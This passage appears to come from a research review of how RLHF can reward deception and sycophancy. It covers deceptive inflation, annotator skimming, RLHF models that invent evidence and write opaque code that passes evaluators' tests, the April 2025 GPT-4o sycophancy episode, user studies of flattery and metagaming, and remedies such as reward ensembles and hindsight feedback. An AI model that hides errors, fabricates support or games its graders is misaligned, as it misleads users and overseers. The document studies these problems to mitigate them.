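Training on this user's choices would teach the assistant to hide errors. Showing errors would look better to the user only if they thought that more than half of all empty logs concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better than the one it is compared with and raters overestimate its work more than the other policy's. The definition does not require the model to intend this.

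Raters can also underestimate good work. Another package might install silently when it succeeds, so an empty log means either success or no attempt. A "verbose" setting would show that the installation worked, but the user would rather not see the long log it produces, so success is worth 2 instead of 3. Failures still produce an error message and are worth −1. The result depends on how likely the user thinks it is that an empty log means success.

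| What the assistant does | Real average value | How it looks to a suspicious user (10%) | How it looks to a trusting user (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 1.0 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| Installs with the long log | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The suspicious user's choices would teach the assistant to produce the long log, while the trusting user's would teach it to do nothing. Installing quietly is the best option, but it never looks best to either user, because skipping always leaves a clean log and a real attempt sometimes leaves an error. Lang and colleagues call the long log overjustification, meaning the policy gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A chat answer padded only to look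 thorough would be a similar waste.

They prove that when the best-looking policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look the best, raters must overestimate the best-looking policy more than the truly best one, underestimate it less, or both. This follows because how good a policy looks equals its real value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The same problem affects DPO.

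Raters who knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly would be right on average. In the first example, a user who knew that the assistant always hid its errors would treat every empty log as a failure, so hiding errors would no longer improve the assistant's ratings. But a reward model reflects what raters believed when they made the comparisons, and the policy keeps changing after that.

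Even if developers knew those beliefs, they might not be able to correct for them. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so developers cannot learn from any number of comparisons how much the user values each outcome separately. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary training missed the best policy, and training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. The examples were deliberately tiny and used simulated raters, so they show how the problem arises but not how common it is.

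### How much raters read

Raters can also miss evidence that is in front of them. Ziegler and colleagues suspected this in 2019 because their labellers favoured copied summaries, but they did not record how the labellers read the texts.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what annotators read by blurring the text on the screen and revealing it only around the mouse cursor. They recruited 300 people online and asked each to choose the more helpful response in ten pairs. The study used 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, and three people judged each one.

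On average, participants paused long enough for the pause to be recorded on only 55% of the words in the responses. They skipped less than this suggests, because readers pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the". Participants skipped few words at the start of a response and more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. The researchers conclude that people often decided before they had finished reading.

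Stopping early can be reasonable if one response has plainly misunderstood the question. The study also found no sign that skimming made raters less consistent. Raters who agreed with each other covered 58% of the text, and those who disagreed covered 57%. But raters can agree and still miss the same mistake, for example if an answer about leftover rice ends with a dangerous storage time and all three raters stop before the last sentence. The researchers did not test whether the skipped passages contained errors.

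A rater may read a mistake and still not penalise it. In one pair, the user had asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other said the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is that "it's used as a weapon". A participant lingered over that phrase and then chose that response.

Participants reread the response they ended up choosing in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. De Langis and colleagues suggest that participants were confirming a choice more than checking what was wrong with the alternative. These figures may not apply to ordinary rating work, because some pilot participants found that uncovering text with a mouse slowed them down, and the researchers had excluded the longest tenth of the examples.

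### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Limited checking does more harm if training steers a model towards the mistakes that raters miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

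The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people who judged such arguments without a time limit and one that had learned from ordinary Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people checked programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with one another (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

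They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python to judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The evaluators did not know which model had produced each output. Readers had three minutes per question, and programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
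|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for such arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder problems can't explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

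If correctness had not changed, a rough calculation from the figures for approval and wrong verdicts would attribute all of the extra approval in programming to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, about 8.4 of the 9.4 points would have gone to wrong answers. With the other reward model, approval of wrong answers would have risen by about 11 points, and approval of correct ones would have fallen by about 5.

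The models produced these effects in different ways. The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical. After training, its invented evidence was more plausible and its arguments were more consistent. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of supporting statistics that the model had made up. The trained programming model's programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's own tests.

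Carelessness doesn't explain the decline, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nor do a few gullible people account for it, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained.

Models rewarded for true correctness misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. In programming, the researchers designed the reward to imitate shallow checking, so that result shows what happens if raters check only simple cases. The question-answering results are closer to ordinary preference training, because the rewards came from human judgements. Those reward models may have had errors of their own, but people with limited time also accepted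 the answers that exploited the models, so predicting such people's choices more accurately would not have solved the problem.

Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so nobody could check one fully in the three minutes allowed. People with more time would probably catch more errors, though the experiment did not test this. The models were small and are now old, so the error rates don't apply directly to current assistants. But the same mechanism could be harder to notice in a stronger model if its mistakes took longer to find.

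### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users have no fixed time limit, but they often give feedback before they know how the advice turned out. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based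 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weight between two rewards can reverse which reply a model learns to favour. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the reward from user ratings scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank reply leads by 0.1 points. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that flatters 30% of the time, the share of flattering replies would fall to 14% in the first case and rise to 76% in the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not give the real weights, but they show how a change that looks harmless in one mixture of rewards can reverse the model's preference in another.

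Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI gave their response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

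The trial was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users' immediate approval had helped make the model sycophantic, measuring the same kind of approval was unlikely to reveal the problem.

Returning to the earlier version restored more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy, but doesn't show which part. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Neither account compares versions trained with and without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also said that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests with user profiles make some effect from memory plausible.

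It is also unclear whether the thumbs signal introduced rater error or reward-model error. OpenAI said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, which would be rater error when the agreement didn't help the user. But a reward model trained to predict the ratings could also have exaggerated a weak preference for agreement.

### Which replies users trust

Experiments with users give better evidence on whether people reward unhelpful approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports tests of 11 models, followed by three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. The study concerns models' approval of the user's actions or character, a broader kind of sycophancy than agreement with false claims.

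When users asked for general advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the poster in all of them, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51%. In a third set of statements, which described harmful actions such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

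The "49% more often than humans" in the article's summary appears to mean 49 percentage points, not a relative increase. The rates for the three datasets were 48, 51 and 47 points above their baselines, taking the baseline for harmful actions as zero, and these average about 49. A relative increase of 49% on a base of 39% would give only 58%.

The rates also leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. For a typical model, only about 1,430 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions did either, so the 47% that endorsed the action make up roughly one in ten of all replies. This may understate approval, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took a neutral reply as support.

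In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which the Reddit community had blamed the poster. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did, or one that did not.

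The table shows the effect of the endorsing reply or model in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
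| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Cheng and colleagues also express these effects as percentages of the average rating in the other group. In the live chat and the experiment that varied the reply's tone, willingness to return was 13% higher, and trust was 6–9% higher, depending on the experiment and the kind of trust. These percentages compare average ratings, so they don't mean that 13% more people would return. In one analysis, the researchers did count the people who apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person in the conflict. The share was 75% after a critical reply and 50% after an endorsing one.

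Participants trusted the same replies more and rated them more highly when the researchers attributed them to a person rather than a machine. But the stated author made no significant difference to how far an endorsing reply changed people's view of the conflict, so knowing that a machine wrote it did not protect them from its influence. Participants often called the endorsing models "objective", "fair" or "honest", although those models' replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view.

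Random assignment largely makes up for not knowing who was really at fault in the live-chat conflicts. Some participants may have been right to feel reassured, but on average the two groups should have had equally good cases. They still left with different opinions of their own conduct because of the replies they received. The participants' judgement of a reply therefore could not have been a reliable guide to whether it had helped them see the conflict accurately.

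The study had no neutral condition, so it can't show whether endorsement raised people's ratings or criticism lowered them. It measured intentions immediately after the conversation and did not follow what happened to the relationships. A user who decides not to apologise may also sometimes be right.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that training on users' immediate satisfaction has already made models more sycophantic. They trained no models to test this, but their figures can be used to estimate how strongly such ratings could push a model towards sycophancy. The published margin of error implies that quality ratings in the live chat had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a person who had talked to the endorsing model would give a higher rating than a person from the other group about 59% of the time. If raters comparing the two kinds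 of reply also preferred the endorsing one 59% of the time, training with a perfect reward model and β = 0.25 would raise the share of endorsing replies from 30% to 65%. Raters who see both replies side by side might choose differently.

### Sycophancy in newer assistants

The withdrawn GPT-4o update and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested no longer represent the best assistants. In its GPT-5 system card, which describes its tests of the model, OpenAI reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. It also reported that Sonnet 5 was less well aligned overall than Anthropic's more capable recent models.

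These are the developers' assessments of their own models. The assistants that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested still differed widely in how often they agreed inappropriately, though some were older models.

Newer models may also be better at working out what a grader will reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A test for sycophancy works best when the tester knows that the user's claim is false. Such a test is harder to design for a family quarrel, where the tester, like the assistant, has heard only one side.

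## What attempted remedies reveal about the cause

Whether a remedy works can help show what caused the problem. Suppose an assistant gives bad advice about leftover rice. If the cause is a reward model that predicts raters' choices poorly, the advice should improve when developers make those predictions more accurate, whether by collecting more comparisons, combining several reward models or retraining on the policy's latest answers. If the raters themselves preferred the bad advice, these remedies should not help, because a more accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' mistake more closely. The advice should then improve only if developers change what raters know when they judge or what training rewards. If the cause is optimisation pressure, stopping training earlier should help.

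| Remedy | Cause that predicts it will help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles of reward models | Reward-model error that differs between models | Less overoptimisation, but shared errors remain |
| Retraining on new answers | Reward-model error on unusual answers | Large gains that level off after about three rounds |
| Audits against gold reward | Reward-model error | Frequent mild audits beat rare severe ones |
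| Rebalanced comparisons | Reward-model error from surface features | Closer to people on three features, further away on two |
| Edits inside a trained reward model | Reward-model error from surface features | Small, mixed changes in bias, with overall accuracy kept |
| Penalty on agreement | Either kind of error | The minimal version is untested |
| Reward without raters | Either kind of error | Far fewer answers abandoned under pressure |
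| Feedback after simulated consequences | Rater error | Much greater benefit at equal initial satisfaction |
| Stronger KL penalty | Any faulty reward under strong optimisation | Prevents the decline but gives up some of the gain |
| Reward without the typicality term | Typicality bias | No direct test found |

Several of these remedies would help under more than one diagnosis. Most of the experiments also measure success by a gold model or by people's preferences, so they cannot detect rater error. Testing for rater error requires a measure of benefit that does not depend on anyone's approval.

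### Ensembles and the mistakes they share

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five. All five learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data.

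Which answer an ensemble prefers can depend on how it combines its members' scores. Suppose one member gives a padded answer 3 points and the other four give it 0, while all five give a clear answer 0.5. The padded answer wins on the average score, by 0.6 to 0.5. It loses if the ensemble uses each answer's lowest score, which is 0 for the padded answer and 0.5 for the clear one. It also loses if the ensemble subtracts half the variance from the average, which gives the padded answer −0.12 and leaves the clear one at 0.5.

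Coste and colleagues tested all three methods on best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws. Using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented overoptimisation, even with a quarter of the training labels reversed. Averaging did not prevent it with these noisy labels. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation completely.

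Much of the damage in this experiment therefore came from errors that varied between reward models by chance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got a less encouraging result with human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. For a given task and model size, all 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, which fits the evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models.

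Combining the reward models' scores did not remove mistakes that all the models made, so some faults survived in every ensemble. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Summarisers became too wordy when trained for quality and too brief when trained for factual consistency.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy converges on the one that is optimal for the members' average reward. That is the right policy if the members' errors average to zero, but if every member overrates padding, adding members only makes the overrating more consistent. A hundred reward models that often fail to detect when a response gives reasons would all learn the same bonus for length from the same data.

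Reward models in an ensemble can therefore share errors that don't come from raters, so an ensemble's failure doesn't prove rater error. An ensemble can also do worse than a single reward model. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of the scores given by two reward models, each built on a different base model. Model judges preferred its responses to the starting model's 61% of the time, compared with 67% for policies trained on a single reward model.

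### New comparisons for new answers

A reward model learns from answers written before optimisation changes the policy. Developers can collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process. The Study used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts.

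After one round of training, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the reference model. After four rounds, it stayed positive at similar distances. Pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from the reference model each time gave the best results. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

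Pooling gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so the amount of data could explain part of the gain. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though they had no more data than the first model. It therefore mattered which answers the comparisons covered. This supports Gao and colleagues' suggestion that reward models fail on answers unlike those in their training data.

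Retraining the reward model did not always repair the policy. When each round continued from the previous policy, average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's loss of variety, which left later rounds with few different responses to learn from. A fault that remains after the reward model improves may therefore still have come from errors in an earlier reward model.

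Audits bring the gold reward into training more directly. Wang and colleagues checked some of the policy's responses during training and penalised it for proxy reward that the gold reward did not support. When the expected penalty was the same, frequent audits with small penalties improved the final responses more than rare audits with large ones. This is further evidence that better information about the gold reward reduces reward-model error. Outside such an experiment, somebody has to do the auditing, and an auditor who shares the raters' mistakes would base penalties on them.

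### Correcting a preference for surface features

If rewarding length already fits the data best, adding similar comparisons would not remove that reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore added comparisons that penalised the features they had studied. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Training on the new pairs taught the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to the rejected answer with the added feature. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to limit side effects.

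After this training, the reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The correction reduced disagreement between the reward models and people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the correction, the models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's and their preference for flattery was slightly weaker, so training against these features moved the models away from people's choices.

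The improvements on jargon and vagueness are good evidence of reward-model error, because the reward models moved closer to human preferences that had not changed. The result for lists is harder to interpret. The correction damaged a sound preference if lists help users, but if people overvalue lists, it may have brought the reward closer to real helpfulness, even though the change appears as a loss on this measure. The researchers did not train policies on the corrected reward models, so the experiment can't show whether assistants would have improved.

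Removing the suspect data seems to work less well than adding counterexamples. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), deleting the format-biased training pairs only partly removed the preference for bold text and lists, and RewardBench performance dropped substantially. A comparison that favours a list may also show which answer is more accurate, so deleting it removes that information along with the format bias.

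Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, corrected reward models without retraining them. They looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scored an answer, they fixed each of these neurons at its median activity, so that it no longer varied with the answer. They edited fewer than 2% of the neurons.

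The direct effect on bias was small. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer was the shorter one, one reward model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0% and the other's from 89.3% to 89.4%. Results for the other features were mixed, and accuracy fell on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. Overall accuracy rose by less than 0.2 points for both models.

A simple penalty on length had a much larger effect. It raised the first reward model's accuracy on the same kind of pairs to 85.1%, although accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs where the better answer was longer. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids this trade-off, but their method also corrects much less of the bias.

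They then used the edited reward models to label comparisons and trained two assistants on the labels with DPO. These assistants won more often on AlpacaEval than assistants trained with the unedited reward models in three of four cases, and in all four after a correction for length. But their answers were about as long as before. In one case the average length went from 2,193 to 2,201, whereas the length penalty reduced it to 1,571. So the gains can't have come mainly from removing a preference for long answers. They are also weak evidence of a benefit to users, because GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers and is biased towards formatting.

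*BiasReducer* (2026) reports higher accuracy with its newer method for every combination of reward model and bias-focused benchmark it tested. Like the other corrections, the method requires someone to decide beforehand which preferences are biases.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for sycophancy that leaves the comparisons alone and changes the reward. When the user's prompt contains a false belief, training subtracts a fixed number of points from every response that agrees with it. Their theorem gives the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement. With β as the KL coefficient, it is

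β × ln(M_agree / M_correct)

or zero if this is negative. M_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing responses, and M_correct is the same average over its corrections.

If every agreeing response scores 0.5 points more than every correction, the penalty is 0.5 points. When scores vary, the penalty depends on how strongly developers optimise. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, a penalty of 0.33 points at β = 1 brings agreement back from 37% to 30%. At β = 0.5, optimisation already reduces agreement, so the penalty is zero.

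The penalty guarantees that the policy will agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model did. Of the policies that meet this condition, it gives the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. It lowers the probability of all agreeing responses by the same factor, so the reward model's other preferences still apply among the agreeing responses and among the rest. But if the reference model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, the trained policy may do so just as often.

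The guarantee also requires a detector that reliably identifies which user beliefs are false, since a penalty on all agreement would penalise the assistant for correctly confirming that the rice should go in the bin. The detector must also recognise implied agreement, such as explaining how to reheat the rice without mentioning the danger.

Suppose the reference model agrees openly 20% of the time and by implication 10% of the time, and the detector catches only open agreement. If agreement earns 0.5 points more reward and β = 0.1, a 0.5-point penalty on open agreement lowers the policy's total agreement only from about 98% to 96%. Nearly all of that agreement is now implied, so the detector would catch agreement only about 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation could exploit a detector's errors in this way.

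They have not tested the minimal penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Such a success is weak evidence about the cause, because the penalty cancels a reward for agreement whether that reward came from the raters or from the reward model's mistakes.

### Rewards that do not use raters

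A more radical remedy is to stop using raters. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained a model with a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for eliciting honest answers when nobody can check them. The model answers the same true-or-false question several times, and each time it also predicts what its other answers will be. A response gets a higher reward if its answer is more common than predicted, and also if its own prediction is accurate.

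For example, if 10 of 16 responses contain the answer "false" and all 16 predicted an even split, the first part of the reward is ln(0.625/0.5) = 0.22 for "false" and −0.29 for "true". The calculation uses no correct answers and no human preferences. The proof that honest answers earn more than sycophantic ones assumes a large group of responses and treats each as a strategic agent with beliefs about the others.

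On the researchers' test questions, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from the user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The reward worked about as well as training on correct answers but needed considerably more computing power.

Accuracy measures benefit independently of approval, so this was a real improvement. It also shows that much of the sycophancy was not due to missing knowledge, since the model learned to resist pressure without being trained on correct answers. But Mytsyk and colleagues replaced the whole reward, so their result does not show whether raters or a reward model caused the original sycophancy. The method also can't correct errors that the model makes confidently, because it never checks answers against the truth.

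### Judging advice after its consequences

The clearest way to test for rater error is to change what raters know and keep the rest of training the same. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see a table of product features and prices, so the customer had to ask whether a television met a requirement such as 8K resolution.

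A large language model played the customers and supplied the preferences. In the ordinary version, it compared two conversations immediately after deciding what to buy. In the hindsight version, it first learned from a simulation whether the purchase had met the customer's requirement. Satisfaction rose during training in both versions, but actual benefit fell with immediate feedback and rose with hindsight. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the options had it.

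Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two shopping chatbots, both trained with DPO from the same starting model. They scored each person's benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on its price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
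| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, although those who used the one trained on immediate feedback would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Their initial ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited, while ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight did.

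A reward model that predicted these first ratings perfectly would have given the better chatbot little or no advantage, and more comparisons or a larger ensemble would not have changed that. The experiment is stronger evidence of rater error than corrections to reward models can provide, because the researchers measured benefit separately from satisfaction and changed only the information available to the rater.

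However, the error was mainly due to ignorance. Customers wanted a suitable television but could not tell whether they were getting one, and the simulated consequence supplied that information. It is less clear that hindsight would correct a liking for flattery. On a separate sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight. These differences are small, and the raters during training were also simulated, so the size of the effect might differ with human raters.

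Simulated consequences help only if the simulation is roughly accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort a simulation that does not depend on what it told the user. But if the simulation wrongly assumed that reheating makes leftover rice safe, it would show a healthy user every time, and the judge would reward the dangerous advice more confidently than before.

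### Why stopping early limits the damage

A KL penalty reduces the effect of every difference in reward, whether or not the difference is justified. Suppose a clear answer scores 1 point more than an ordinary one and its quality justifies the difference, while a padded answer scores 1.5 points more than the ordinary one with no improvement in quality. At a penalty weight of β = 0.1, optimisation multiplies the padded answer's probability by a factor 148 times as large as the clear answer's. At β = 1, the ratio is only 1.6, but the clear answer's advantage over the ordinary one also shrinks, from a factor of about 22,000 to 2.7. No value of β favours the clear answer over the padded one, because the penalty applies equally to justified and unjustified points.

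A penalty can act like early stopping, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because it keeps the policy where the reward model is still fairly reliable. It doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes, which will matter again if developers weaken the penalty or train for longer against the same scores.

In Coste and colleagues' experiment, optimisation pressure did harm mainly by exploiting errors in the reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and this lowered the final gold reward. With a cautious ensemble of reward models, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and caused no noticeable loss in performance. Because the ensemble gave a better reward, the policy could safely optimise under a penalty one-twentieth as large.

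Stopping early would also limit the damage from rater error. If raters prefer the wrong advice about rice, a policy that stays close to a sensible reference model will give it less often. An improvement after earlier stopping therefore shows that strong optimisation made things worse, but not whether it magnified the raters' mistakes or the reward model's. Optimisation can reduce variety even when neither is mistaken, because it can make a policy almost always give a response that only 51% of raters prefer.

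### The missing test of typicality bias

Researchers could test Zhang and colleagues' theory of typicality bias by subtracting α × log ref(y) from the reward. If the reward contains that term, as the theory holds, removing it should return equally good answers to their proportions in the reference model. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that does this in a preference-trained language model and then measures variety. Verbalized sampling doesn't test this because it changes the prompt and not the reward.

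*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) separately weights the two parts of the KL penalty, which normally share the weight β. The entropy part rewards the policy for varied responses, and the cross-entropy part penalises responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. Giving the entropy part more weight produced more diverse stories of similar quality. According to the paper, the ordinary penalty favours majority preferences.

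The method's success also fits the typicality-bias explanation, because the same change would counteract that bias. If a is the weight on variety and b the weight on the reference model's probabilities, equally good answers have probabilities proportional to ref(y)^((b + α)/a). Setting a to b + α makes the exponent 1. For the three coffee jokes with α equal to β, doubling the weight on variety would restore the original shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.

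*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the base model's log-probability from the reward for correct answers, which is almost exactly the correction that typicality bias calls for. But the paper concerns reasoning tasks, where the reward depends on correctness and not on raters' preference for familiar wording. Outputs narrow under this training too, which suggests that typicality bias is not the only cause. Karouzos and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning started directly from the base model, the loss of variety depended on the task. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

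*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that correcting a reward model's biases during training preserved variety in image generation. The correction was not specific to typicality, and the result may not carry over to text.

Even a direct test would need careful design, because subtracting log-probability from the reward increases variety whether or not raters have a typicality bias. If raters have no such bias (α is zero) and researchers subtract 0.5β × log ref(y), the exponent falls to 0.5 and the jokes' shares become 42%, 32% and 26%, so the jokes are more varied than before.

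Changing the comparisons would be more informative. Researchers could train one reward model on ordinary human choices and another on the same number of choices, weighted so that the more typical of two equally good answers wins half the time. They would then train one policy against each reward model, using the same reference model and the same β. If the policy trained on the balanced choices kept clearly more variety at equal quality, typicality bias in the comparisons would be a cause of the narrowing. The reference model would need plenty of variety left, since the Olmo models had lost most of theirs before preference training began.
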